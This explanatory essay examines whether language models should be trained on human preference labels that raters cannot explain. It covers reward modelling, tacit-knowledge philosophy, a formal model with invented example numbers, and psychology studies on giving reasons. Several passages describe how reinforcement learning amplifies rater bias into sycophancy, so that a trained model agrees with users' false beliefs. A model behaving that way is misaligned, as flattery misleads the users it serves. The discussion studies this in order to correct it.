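# Tacit versus articulable preferences as training signal for language models

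## How preferences train a model, and what it means to be able to explain one

Developers train chat assistants partly on human comparisons. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training then makes the language model more likely to write answers of that kind. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters usually give no reason for their choices, and often they have none ready. Some of these unexplained choices reflect sound judgement and some reflect habit, bias or random guessing, so developers have to decide how far to trust a preference that no one can explain.

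Machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* includes a pair of answers like those that raters compare. Two models received the request "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish." One answer is in neat rhymed couplets ("Though the bowl was small and round"). The other rhymes only occasionally and plays on the folk belief about goldfish memory ("Three seconds of memory, they say"). Neither poem is correct or incorrect. Suppose that a rater picks the looser poem without hesitation and, when asked why, can only say that it reads better.

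### From a pair of answers to a trained model

The two poems and the rater's choice make up a preference pair: two answers to one prompt, with a label recording which one the rater preferred. Developers collect many thousands of these and train a second network on them, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The numbers should reproduce the raters' choices, and a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 makes the connection:

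$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B. Suppose the reward model gives the looser poem 1.5 and the rhymed poem 0.5. Then $e^{1.5} \approx 4.48$ and $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, and 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65) is about 0.73, so about 73 raters in 100 should pick the looser poem. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%, because only the difference counts. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

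Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels it has seen as probable as possible. The loss on one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked the looser poem and 1.31 if the rater picked the rhymed one, so a less probable label moves the scores more. The calculation doesn't use the rater's reasons, and it tends to leave out even the strength of the preference. Lambert notes in the textbook chapter *Preference Data* that some early projects had raters mark their choice on an eight-point scale and then reduced every mark to a binary signal.

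Reinforcement learning comes next. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model toward whatever scores higher, subject to a penalty for drifting too far:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

In this expression, $y$ is an answer, $\pi$ is the language model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a copy from before this stage, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two have diverged, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that divergence is penalized. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is accurate only on answers resembling those it learned from. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the separate reward model and use, as the score in the Bradley-Terry formula, the change in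 the language model's probability for an answer relative to the earlier copy. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, therefore trains the language model directly on the pairs, with the same bare labels.

The 2017 method was designed for goals nobody knew how to write down, which matters for the dispute over unexplained labels. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train game-playing agents and simulated robots on tasks where people can only "recognize" good behaviour. Their contractors read a description of one or two sentences, compared clips one to two seconds long, and averaged three to five seconds per choice, which left little time to compose reasons. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, although the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward for it by hand. To allow for bad labels, they excluded pairs that a contractor called incomparable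 and modelled a 10% chance that the rater had answered at random.

The stakes are higher for language because a single score for an answer has to cover many things. Lambert's list includes helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, as well as the rater's psychology, culture and the on-screen interface.

### Knowing without being able to tell

"There are things that we know but cannot tell," as the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, put it. A cyclist keeps upright without being able to say how, and may even hold a wrong theory of it. People pick out a familiar face at a glance, yet any description they give would fit millions of others. (The British police of the time had witnesses build a likeness from a file of 550 facial characteristics, and even that, Polanyi remarks, served only as one clue among others.)

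Polanyi's explanation distinguishes two kinds of awareness. A person riding a bicycle attends to the ride while relying on small muscular corrections, and a person recognizing a face attends to the whole face while relying on particulars such as the set of the eyes. The person relies on these particulars without attending to them, and cannot list them. Reading plausibly works the same way, with the rater attending to a poem while relying on its rhythm and word choice. Polanyi also held that turning one's attention to the particulars disrupts the performance. If this applies to reading, anyone who plans to ask raters for reasons should worry that doing so may disrupt their judgment.

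In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2010) divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Somatic, or bodily, tacit knowledge lets a cyclist balance. Collective tacit knowledge, such as the rules of a language or how to ride a bicycle in traffic, belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living there. Relational tacit knowledge goes untold only because someone is keeping a secret or hasn't realized that the listener needs to know it. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a later reply to reviewers, Collins holds that people could in principle spell out the relational and somatic kinds, but not the collective kind, at least as far as anyone can foresee.

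For a rater comparing texts, bodily knowledge probably matters little, apart perhaps from an ear for rhythm. Collective knowledge matters a good deal, because whether an image is a cliché or a reply is condescending depends on what a community of readers has met too often or taken offence at, and that keeps changing. Collins adds that all kinds of tacit knowledge feel the same to the person who has them. A rater who says "it reads better" may have a reason they could give if asked one follow-up question, or one that nobody could write down.

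A rater who cannot explain a choice may also know nothing at all. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critique of Collins's book, argues that it is hard for something to be both tacit and knowledge. It uses one of Collins's own cases, in which scientists in the 1970s built a new type of laser by copying working designs. They included a short electrical lead that the laser needed, without knowing that its length mattered, so it is not clear that their success with the lead counts as knowledge. A rater's habits may not count as knowledge either, and they may not even be useful. It therefore makes sense to reserve the term *tacit preference* for a stable preference that tracks something real in the answers and that its holder cannot put into words. Being unable to explain a choice is not evidence that the preference is stable or that it tracks anything real.

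### Three senses of "articulable"

Polanyi did once write down how to stay on a bicycle: to correct a given lean, steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. No human can ride by that formula, but a robot with fast enough reactions might. Collins concluded that this part of cycling is "not quite so tacit after all". The critique objects that a robot somewhere else changes nothing about what the cyclist knows. The quarrel mostly goes away once one asks who is putting the skill into words, and for whom. The same ambiguity runs through research on preferences, where "articulable" can mean any of these:

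- A preference is articulable *by the rater* if the rater can state the real reason when choosing. The goldfish rater cannot.
- It is articulable *in hindsight* if someone can find the reason later by studying many choices. Polanyi describes an experiment by Lazarus and McCleary, who flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects came to expect the shock at the right syllables, yet named the wrong ones when asked. The experimenters, who had the list, could have stated the rule in a line. In the same way an analyst with a thousand of the goldfish rater's choices might find a steady dislike of tidy end-rhymes.
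- It is articulable *to a judge model* if someone can write the reason down so that a language model, set to evaluate answers, applies it correctly. "Avoids worn-out images" is plain English, but it achieves nothing if the judge model cannot tell which images are worn out.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) call articulability "judge-relative" for this reason in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. Their example is shareability as a criterion for jokes, which people may find hard to assess but a language model may have read enough to handle. They use the judge-model sense throughout. They find that models trained on texts and labels predict real choices better than written criteria do, but they decline to call the difference tacit knowledge.

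A preference can be articulable in one sense and not in another. A rater may give a good reason that no judge model can apply, and an analyst may find a rule that the rater would sincerely deny following. Evidence about what raters can say in the moment therefore does not show what an analyst could recover with more time, and neither kind of evidence shows what a judge model could use.

### Where an unexplained preference comes from

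The goldfish rater's choice could have any of four sources.

- The rater may have a trained ear, and the looser poem may be better in a way that other good readers would confirm. This is tacit skill.
- The choice may be personal taste. This rater is tired of couplets, and another equally sensible reader loves them.
- It may be bias, in which something that is no part of quality tipped the choice. Lambert's examples include length, formatting habits and an opening that counts for too much, along with sycophancy, the pull of an answer that flatters the user or agrees with the user's beliefs. Many such influences lie outside any criterion that a developer would think to put in the instructions.
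- The rater may have had no preference and guessed because the form required an answer.

All four produce the same label, and adding more labels does not separate them. With a hundred raters, the 73% in the worked example could mean that 73 firmly preferred the looser poem and 27 firmly preferred the rhymed one. It could also mean that 46 firmly preferred the looser poem and the other 54 tossed a coin, with half landing on each side. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves in general that anonymous two-way labels determine the overall direction of preference but not whether lasting differences or forced choices produced it. To find out, developers need repeated judgements from the same rater, which reveal lasting differences, and an option to abstain, which reveals forced choices.

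Those additions would identify raters who are guessing, but they would not separate skill from bias. A skilled rater and a rater biased toward long answers will each make the same choice twice, and neither will abstain. Telling them apart takes evidence beyond the labels, such as a test that varies only the length of an answer. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tries another kind of evidence by recording what raters read, skipped and went back to, in the hope of distinguishing differences of opinion from low confidence and carelessness. It found that reading less of an answer was not associated with more disagreement among raters.

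### Whether to keep what nobody can explain

The argument for training only on explained preferences is that other people can check them. If a rater gives a written reason, a second person can judge whether the answer has the fault the rater names and whether that fault deserves correction. A reason such as "I chose it because it was longer" is easy to recognize as weak. With only a label, the second person has no reason to judge, and reinforcement learning then strongly reinforces whatever pattern the reward model has learned, good or bad.

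Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give evidence that noise is a real concern. Drawing on decades of survey research, they argue that people often answer without holding any view, or form one on the spot from whatever comes to mind. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. They expect weak opinions to be common in judgements of harm, but think stable preferences probably underlie many comparisons with a clear difference in quality. Their filter tests only whether a rater answers consistently, so a rater can pass it without giving a reason.

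Others argue for keeping every label because people can often tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one, which is why developers collect comparisons. If anyone could state in full what makes an answer good, developers could train on that statement without raters. Filtering out labels that raters can't explain would also favour preferences that are easy to put into words. Most raters can point to a wrong date, but fewer can say what makes a reply faintly condescending, so the remaining data would teach a model a lot about dates and little about tone. On this view, guesses do limited harm because they fall on both sides and largely cancel out over many labels. Developers who keep every label still have to find and correct for bias separately, since it doesn't cancel out, and Lambert considers this easier for length and formatting than for sycophancy.

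Both camps can accept that unexplained labels mix skill with bias, but they disagree about whether asking raters for reasons separates the two. Keeping only the preferences that raters can explain helps if they explain sound preferences more readily than unsound ones. But if they can explain a choice driven by length as fluently as any other, this filter discards sound judgements they can't explain and keeps the bias, along with a plausible reason for it.

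Developers also have options in between. They can keep every label and ask the rater to add a *rationale*, a written reason for preferring one answer to the other. They can collect *critiques*, which describe what is right or wrong in a single answer and often suggest a change. Lambert counts written feedback among the richer signals that are harder to collect and that few teams use extensively. Or they can write a *rubric*, a list of criteria, and have a judge model score answers against it. Spangher and colleagues observe that developers now improve models mainly through written principles, rubrics and automatic checks. A rationale supplements the label, but a rubric can replace it, and then the model is trained only on the parts of a rater's judgement that someone managed to write down.

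## A formal model of keeping only explained preferences

Dropping unexplained labels can help or hurt, depending on how much sound judgement, bias and guesswork they reflect. A simple model makes this dependence explicit.

Suppose a rater compares answers A and B. Let $D$ be the strength of the rater's pull toward A, and split it into four parts:

$$D = a + t + b + \varepsilon, \qquad Q = a + t$$

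Each part is A's advantage over B in one respect. Articulable merit, $a$, covers differences in quality that the rater can state when choosing, such as a wrong date, because a filter on explanations tests that ability. Tacit merit, $t$, covers differences in quality that influence the rater but that the rater cannot state. Bias, $b$, is the influence of things that are not part of quality, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. True quality, $Q$, includes only $a$ and $t$. The rater picks A if $D$ is positive, and the label is right if $D$ and $Q$ have the same sign.

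Suppose A is the looser of the two goldfish poems. The rater can point out that the rhymed poem scans better, so $a = -1$, but can't describe the looser poem's freshness, so $t = 2$. The looser poem is therefore better by 1. If the rhymed poem's tidy layout biases the rater slightly toward it, $b = -0.5$, the rater still correctly picks the looser poem but has no reason to give, so the filter drops the label. If the bias is stronger, $b = -1.5$, the rater wrongly picks the rhymed poem and can truthfully say that it scans better, so the filter keeps the label.

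The equation has no separate term for personal taste. If a developer is training one language model for everybody, one rater's weariness with couplets acts as noise, because another rater's fondness for them offsets it. Spangher and colleagues use a similar equation, whose last term combines noise with personal preference. Their equation has no term for bias, because they try to remove spurious features from the data first. They use "articulable" in its judge-model sense.

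The filter removes whole pairs, so it can't delete one term and leave the others. It keeps pairs where articulable merit determined the choice and removes those where tacit merit alone did. It also removes pure guesses, if the raters admit to them. It removes bias only where raters can't give a reason for a biased choice, and bias can still determine the choice in an explained pair when the two answers are nearly equal in merit.

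### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. A developer has 1,000 preference pairs, and raters can explain half of them.

| What decided the choice | Pairs | Share of labels right | Labels right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A merit the rater can state | 500 | 85% | 425 |
| Tacit merit | 200 | 75% | 150 |
| Surface bias | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| A guess | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 70.5% | 705 |

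The unexplained half is right in 280 of 500 cases (56%), only slightly better than chance. The 40% figure for bias is somewhat pessimistic, because a surface feature unrelated to quality would point to the better answer half the time. A rate of 40% fits a feature that tends to accompany the worse answer, as flattery might.

Dropping the unexplained labels raises accuracy from 70.5% to 85% but halves the number of labels. To compare the two sets, the developer needs a way to weigh accuracy against quantity. If errors are random, a standard approximation is to count a label that is right with probability $p$ as $(2p-1)^2$ of a perfect label.

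Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, sets out the reasoning, which goes back to Angluin and Laird in 1988. Suppose that labels are wrong at a rate $\eta = 1 - p$, whatever the text. A scoring rule that is truly wrong on a fraction $R$ of pairs disagrees with a label in two cases: the rule is wrong and the label right, or the reverse. Together these come to

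$$(1-\eta)R + \eta(1-R) = \eta + (1-2\eta)R$$

As long as $\eta$ is below one half, a rule with a lower true error also disagrees less with the noisy labels, on average, but noise narrows the gap between rules. For example, rules with true errors of 10% and 20% disagree 22% and 29% of the time with labels that are 85% right, a gap of 7 points. With labels that are 56% right, the gap is 1.2 points. Chance fluctuations shrink only with the square root of the number of labels, so a gap half as wide takes four times as many labels to detect. The number of labels needed is therefore proportional to $1/(1-2\eta)^2$, or equivalently $1/(2p-1)^2$.

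At this rate, the 500 explained labels are worth 245 perfect ones. The unexplained labels are worth about 7 if the learner cannot tell the different kinds apart, although the 200 tacit labels among them would be worth 50 on their own. The formula gives 8 for the biased labels, but squaring removes the minus sign from $2p-1$, which is negative because these labels are wrong more often than right.

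Mixing the two halves also reduces the labels' value. The 2019 paper *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* applies the rule to workers of varying accuracy, and its baseline values labels from randomly chosen workers at the pool's average error rate. Counted equally, all 1,000 labels in the example are worth only 168 perfect ones, much less than the explained half alone.

| Training data | Worth in perfect labels |
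|---|---|
| Explained labels only | 245 |
| All labels, counted equally | 168 |
| All labels, with each unexplained one counting about a sixth as much | 252 |
| Explained and tacit labels, if someone could pick out the tacit ones and weight both by accuracy | 295 |

With these numbers, careful weighting does slightly better than the filter, and both do much better than naive pooling. The last row shows how much the developer would gain by distinguishing tacit skill from bias.

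### Random errors average out and bias does not

The exchange rate assumes that errors are random, and reward models seem to tolerate random errors. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced training labels with random ones and tested reward models on a benchmark where guessing scores 0.5. Accuracy was 0.843 with no random labels, 0.804 with a quarter random, and 0.757 with half random. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), as the number of comparisons grew, performance followed the same trend even when noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels. However, the paper predicts that the trend will take more comparisons to show clearly when labels are noisy.

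Guesses can still make training data worse. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) replaced clear simulated preferences with near-ties, in which each answer had a 40% to 60% chance of winning. Performance on clean test data got worse, and the paper suggests that developers may need to filter out ambiguous pairs. But developers could find many of these pairs by letting annotators abstain, without asking them for reasons.

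Bias behaves differently as the data grow. Among 100 guesses, luck might put the wrong labels 10 ahead of the right ones, or the other way round. Among 10,000 guesses the typical imbalance is about 100, only 1% of the total. Among the biased labels in the example, the wrong ones lead by 20% at any size. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same distinction for raters working under stress: shifts that are independent and centred on a stable preference fade with averaging, but a shift that pushes many judgements in one direction can survive it. (Theirs is a hypothesis about stress, with a plan for testing it.)

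The guarantee that Diochnos describes does not cover this kind of bias either. It allows error rates to vary from text to text, but only if every rate is below one half. The biased labels are wrong 60% of the time, so a reward model that fits them well learns to prefer the worse answer.

Reinforcement learning then enlarges the error. Under the objective with a drift penalty $\beta$, the ideal trained model multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Suppose that flattering and frank answers start out equally likely and raters pick the flattering one 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a reward gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. The trained model flatters 88% of the time with $\beta = 0.2$ and 98% with $\beta = 0.1$. Training amplifies sound preferences in the same way, so whether it helps or harms depends on which answer the reward favors.

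Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed this mechanism for a reward model with unlimited data, where random error has vanished but rater bias remains. They also measured the bias toward agreement in public reward models. For each prompt in which a user voiced a false belief, they scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When they generated several answers to each prompt and kept the top-scoring one, agreement rose with the number of answers on those prompts and fell on the others.

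Their proposed remedy keeps the labels and subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. This requires reliably detecting that agreement, which is hard because users often only imply what they believe. Still, a developer who can name a bias can counteract it without discarding every pair whose rater couldn't explain their preference.

### Reward models also read the answers

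The figure of 7 perfect labels comes from treating the unexplained half as a single pool. But a reward model is trained on the texts as well as the labels, and the texts may differ systematically. For example, the winner may be longer in one group of pairs, while in another the lengths match and the winner has fresher images. With enough data, a reward model can learn both patterns, and the tacit labels then contribute closer to their full 50.

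The reward model also learns the length pattern, because length predicts the labels too. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that errors in preference data vary by item, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts, and that reward models tend to memorize erroneous patterns. Even if a reward model separates the two patterns, the developer can't tell from the model which one to remove.

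Research on filtering general training text offers a parallel. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared an unfiltered pool of text with several filtered versions. As computing power grew, the unfiltered pool went from worst to best, but only for models that were large enough and trained long enough. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, looked unlikely ever to do better on the pool than on most of the filtered sets. Low-quality text differs from biased labels, so this result supports keeping noisy data more than keeping biased data.

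### When biased choices come with reasons

The model has so far assumed that the filter removes every biased pair, but psychology experiments suggest it may miss some, because people sometimes invent reasons for choices they made on other grounds. Suppose raters invent reasons for half of the biased pairs. The filtered set then has 600 labels, of which 465 (77.5%) are right. It is worth about 182 perfect labels, down from 245 and not far above the 168 for keeping everything.

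If raters invent reasons for all 200 biased pairs, the filtered set is 72% right and worth 137, which is worse than not filtering. Filtering stops helping when raters invent reasons for about 127 of the biased pairs, or just under two-thirds. Raters might also invent reasons for sound tacit choices, which helps because the filter then keeps good labels, even though the reasons are false. The filter does worse when raters can easily invent a reason for preferring length or flattery but not for preferring good rhythm.

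### Comparisons that the filter removes

Filtering also changes what the labels are about, which a count of them does not measure. It removes every pair in which the answers differ only in tacit merit, meaning merit the rater could not name. Tacit merit still varies among the remaining pairs, but mostly together with merits the rater could name. Suppose the answer with better sources is usually also better written. A reward model can then predict the labels from the sources alone and attribute the value of the prose to them. Reinforcement learning can produce well-sourced answers that read badly but still score high.

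Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested how much this kind of overlap matters. They took answers already scored for truthfulness and instruction-following, and generated labels from a hidden formula that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters. They trained reward models on pairs in which the two scores were correlated to different degrees, then tested them on pairs in which the scores tended to favor different answers.

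| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy where the merits pull apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

An ordinary test on similar data would hardly reveal the problem, since accuracy there falls by less than two points. The correlation need not be extreme, since it was 0.63 across the full dataset they drew on. A judge could score both merits in this experiment, so it demonstrates the mechanism but does not show how large the effect would be for a tacit merit. As a remedy, they favour collecting pairs designed so that the merits vary separately. A developer could do this for a tacit merit by having skilled writers revise only the style of an answer, but raters would often be unable to explain their choices between the two versions, so the filter would delete those choices.

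### Optimizing for part of what matters

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that, under certain conditions, training on a reward that leaves something out improves what the reward covers but makes the rest worse, without limit.

In the model, the world has $L$ attributes that a person values, and more of any attribute is better. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one means less of another. The person gives a machine a reward that mentions only some of the attributes, and the machine raises that reward as far as it can. If the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were any higher, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a rewarded attribute, and get a higher reward.

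Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose the values start at 3, 3, 5 and 5, none can fall below zero, and the reward counts only the first two. The total value is 16. The system first uses spare resources to raise the values to 5, 5, 5 and 5, for a total of 20. It then reduces diversity and well-being to raise the other two further, and ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0. The total is now 14.1, which is lower than at the start, even though the reward has risen throughout.

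The loss in this version is limited because the values can't go below zero. The general theorem requires an omitted attribute that can fall far enough to do serious damage. It also requires that going far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable, which diminishing returns help ensure. Under these conditions, optimizing any incomplete reward for long enough pushes total value below any given level.

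Three of the theorem's assumptions fit the explanation filter only loosely. First, the theorem requires a reward that ignores the omitted attribute completely, but explained labels still partly reflect tacit merit. A rubric that replaces the labels comes closer. Second, improving one merit must come at the expense of another. Adding a caveat to every sentence may ruin the prose, but correcting a date doesn't harm the tone. Third, the theorem assumes optimization to the limit, while developers stop training at some point and penalize drift from the earlier model.

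Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two solutions. The machine can hold the omitted attributes fixed, or the person can keep revising the reward, in small enough steps, to cover whatever currently matters most. Developers do something like the second when they collect fresh comparisons on a newer model's answers. But the filter can make this correction fail for qualities that raters can't articulate. If the tone of the answers has worsened and raters sense it but can't explain it, their labels are the only record of the change, and the filter discards them.

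Unfiltered labels are still unsafe. If a reward model learns from them to score longer answers higher, a language model trained against it will pad its answers, leaving less of their limited space for either kind of merit.

### When each policy wins

The filter works best when raters are mostly wrong or guessing whenever they can't explain their choices. If the explained and unexplained halves are equal in size and the explained labels are 85% right, adding the unexplained labels at full weight helps only if they are at least 64.5% right. In the example they are 56% right. The filter also requires that raters leave most of their biased choices unexplained and that explanations take little time to write. Considering only random error, about 1,460 bare labels of the example's overall quality are as informative as 1,000 pairs put through the filter. If writing reasons adds more than about 46%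 to the time per pair, the developer learns more from the same budget by collecting bare labels, though the extra labels don't reduce bias.

Keeping all preferences, explained or not, works best when the developer can weight labels by their reliability, or when the reward model can separate the patterns and the developer can name and penalize the bad ones. The case for keeping them is stronger if tacit merit competes with articulable merit and training optimizes hard for the reward, because the comparisons that the filter removes then matter out of proportion to their number.

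*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) gives a more general theory of discarding data, which also puts conditions on the filter. It analyses simple linear classifiers and compares keeping only hard examples with using all the data. Discarding most of the data gave lower error only when data were plentiful and the labels accurate; otherwise, using all the data gave the lowest error. The paper also proves that, with plentiful data, poor labels and an excellent filter, the best subset of a given size consists of easy examples. An explanation filter probably favours easy pairs, since obvious differences are the simplest to describe. But "excellent" here means that the filter's judgement closely matches the truth, and the ability to write down a reason may fall well short of that.

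## Psychology experiments on explaining one's preferences

The formal model assumed that raters choose first and that the developer then sorts the labels by whether they come with a reason. But psychology experiments have found that asking people why they like something can change their preference, and that the reasons people give can be false. Most of these experiments measure what people can say around the time they choose, so they concern preferences the rater can articulate.

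### Jams and college courses

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 college students taste five strawberry jams that experts had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 45th in a longer list. Half the students then wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the other half, the control group, wrote about why they had chosen their major. According to Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel's teaching video on the procedure, the experimenter then threw these sheets away. A second experimenter, who didn't know which student had written what, collected anonymous ratings of the jams on a nine-point scale.

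The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks report in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* that the control group's ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For the students who had written reasons, the figure was 0.11. If the five jams are numbered from the experts' favourite to their least favourite, a student who orders them 2, 3, 1, 5, 4 from best to worst has a correlation of 0.6 with the experts, and one who orders them 3, 2, 5, 1, 4 has a correlation of 0.1.

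In the second study, 243 students chose among college courses, and the benchmark was how students had evaluated those courses. One group analysed the reasons for their feelings about the courses, another rated every attribute of every course, and a control group did neither. Both kinds of thinking led to choices further from the benchmark than the control group's. According to Wilson and Schooler, analysing reasons can draw attention to poor criteria, while rating every attribute can make all the options seem average, so that people distinguish less between them. Scoring answers against a long rubric is similar to rating every attribute, so a rater may stop noticing a difference that was obvious on first reading.

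An experiment by Nalini Ambady, which The MIT Press Reader also describes, produced a similar result. Participants watched short clips of college teachers and rated how effective they were. In Ambady's earlier work, such ratings had agreed closely with those of students who had spent a whole semester with the teacher. In this experiment, one group simply gave ratings, one counted backward in nines from 1,000 while watching, one spent a minute listing reasons after each clip, and one sat idle for a minute before rating. The group that listed reasons was much less accurate than the other three, which were about equally accurate. Delay alone can't explain the result, since the idle minute did no harm.

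### Posters that people came to regret

One objection to the jam study is that a shopper who prefers a different brand from the experts has done nothing wrong. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues raise this objection in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), so they used the chooser's own opinion a few weeks later as the benchmark instead.

Forty-three women at the University of Virginia looked at five posters. Two were paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a photograph of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break." Half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the other half wrote about their studies and career plans. All of them then rated the posters. The experimenter told each woman she could take one home, and left the room while she chose from bins of copies rolled up so that only the blank side showed.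 On average 25 days later, a caller who didn't know which group each woman had been in asked whether she still had the poster, whether she had hung it, whether she planned to keep it, how much she liked it, and how much she would sell it for.

| | Wrote about their studies | Wrote reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average liking for the art posters (1–9) | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Average liking for the humorous posters (1–9) | 3.9 | 5.5 |
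| Took home an art poster | 20 of 21 | 14 of 22 |
| Later satisfaction (0 is average) | +0.26 | −0.26 |

The written reasons suggest why the ratings moved. On average the women found 1.95 things to like about a humorous poster and 0.92 to dislike. For the art posters the numbers were closer, at 1.59 and 1.20. The women apparently found it easier to explain the appeal of a humorous poster, such as one of a cat on a rope, than that of a Monet. The attitude implied by a woman's reasons also closely matched the ratings she gave afterwards, with an average correlation of 0.93.

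Wilson and colleagues propose that people often don't know exactly why they like something. When asked, they give reasons that sound plausible and are easy to put into words. If those reasons conflict with their first reaction, they adopt the attitude the reasons imply and act on it. Later they forget the reasons, return to their usual view, and regret the choice.

In the formal model, writing reasons gives articulable merit more weight and tacit merit less. The looser goldfish poem scored −1 on articulable merit and +2 on tacit merit. If writing reasons doubles the weight of articulable merit and halves that of tacit merit, the poem's total becomes −2 + 1 = −1. The rater then picks the rhymed poem and honestly explains that it scans better. A filter on explanations keeps this label, even though asking for a reason changed it from right to wrong.

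The regret part of the explanation has less support than the rest. If the women were dissatisfied because writing reasons had led them to the wrong poster, those who wrote reasons but still took an art poster should have been as happy as the control group. They scored −0.10, against 0.23 for controls who took an art poster. The six women in the reasons group who took a humorous poster and answered the later call scored −0.45, the lowest of all, as the theory predicts. Wilson and colleagues don't rely on this comparison because the subgroups are tiny and were formed by the women's own choices. Still, writing reasons may have dampened enjoyment in some other way.

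### Who is likely to change their mind

The proposed mechanism applies only when the reasons that are easiest to state conflict with the first reaction. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a can opener, where the few plausible reasons for liking one are probably the real ones, so explaining the preference does no harm. Judging an answer that contains a wrong date is similar, while judging the tone of a condolence letter is closer to judging the Monet.

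Knowledge seems to help too. Among women who had taken few art courses, the group that wrote reasons liked the art posters less than the controls did (5.56 against 7.39) and the humorous ones more (6.08 against 3.63). Among women who had taken more, the two groups' ratings were closer, at 6.50 against 6.25 for the art posters and 4.97 against 4.17 for the humorous ones. The difference between the more and less knowledgeable women did not reach statistical significance, but Wilson and two colleagues had found the same pattern with political attitudes in 1989. Knowledgeable people tend to hold beliefs that agree with each other, so whichever ones come to mind support the view they already had. If this holds for text, requiring explanations would do the most damage to labels from raters working outside their field.

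Earlier studies cited by Wilson and colleagues found no such disruptive effect when people thought about a feeling without trying to explain it. A developer could therefore ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer, or how they reacted while reading it, with less risk than asking them why they prefer it.

### Describing a face

Putting an impression into words can also interfere with a judgement that has a right answer. For *Registered Replication Report* (2014), Alogna, Attaya and colleagues had many laboratories repeat a 1990 experiment by Schooler and Engstler-Schooler. Participants watch a video of a simulated bank robbery, and some then describe the robber in writing while others list American states and their capitals. Everyone later tries to pick the robber out of a lineup. In the 1990 experiment, according to the report, those who had written a description did 25% worse, an effect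 psychologists call verbal overshadowing.

The effect replicated, but its size depended on when participants wrote their description. Those who wrote it straight after the video were 4% less likely than the control group to pick the robber from the lineup. Those who wrote it 20 minutes later were 16% less likely. This is the best-tested result in the area, and it supports Polanyi's suspicion that attending to the particulars of a performance can spoil it. It is only indirect evidence about raters, though, because a lineup tests memory and raters can see both answers on the screen.

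### Consistency from one rating to the next

A stable preference should lead to the same judgement twice. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis (2009) tested whether deliberation makes people less consistent in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*. Participants rated a set of things, then rated them again 40 to 50 minutes later, mixed with some new ones. The researchers told some participants to think hard and find clear reasons before each rating, and others to go with their first impression. The figures show how far ratings moved between sessions on a 50-point scale.

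| What people rated | Participants | Thought hard | First impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese characters | 32 | 7.85 | 5.83 |
| Paintings | 73 | 3.82 | 3.09 |
| Jellybean flavours | 60 | 4.72 | 3.19 |
| Apartments with nine attributes | 90 | 6.60 | 5.18 |
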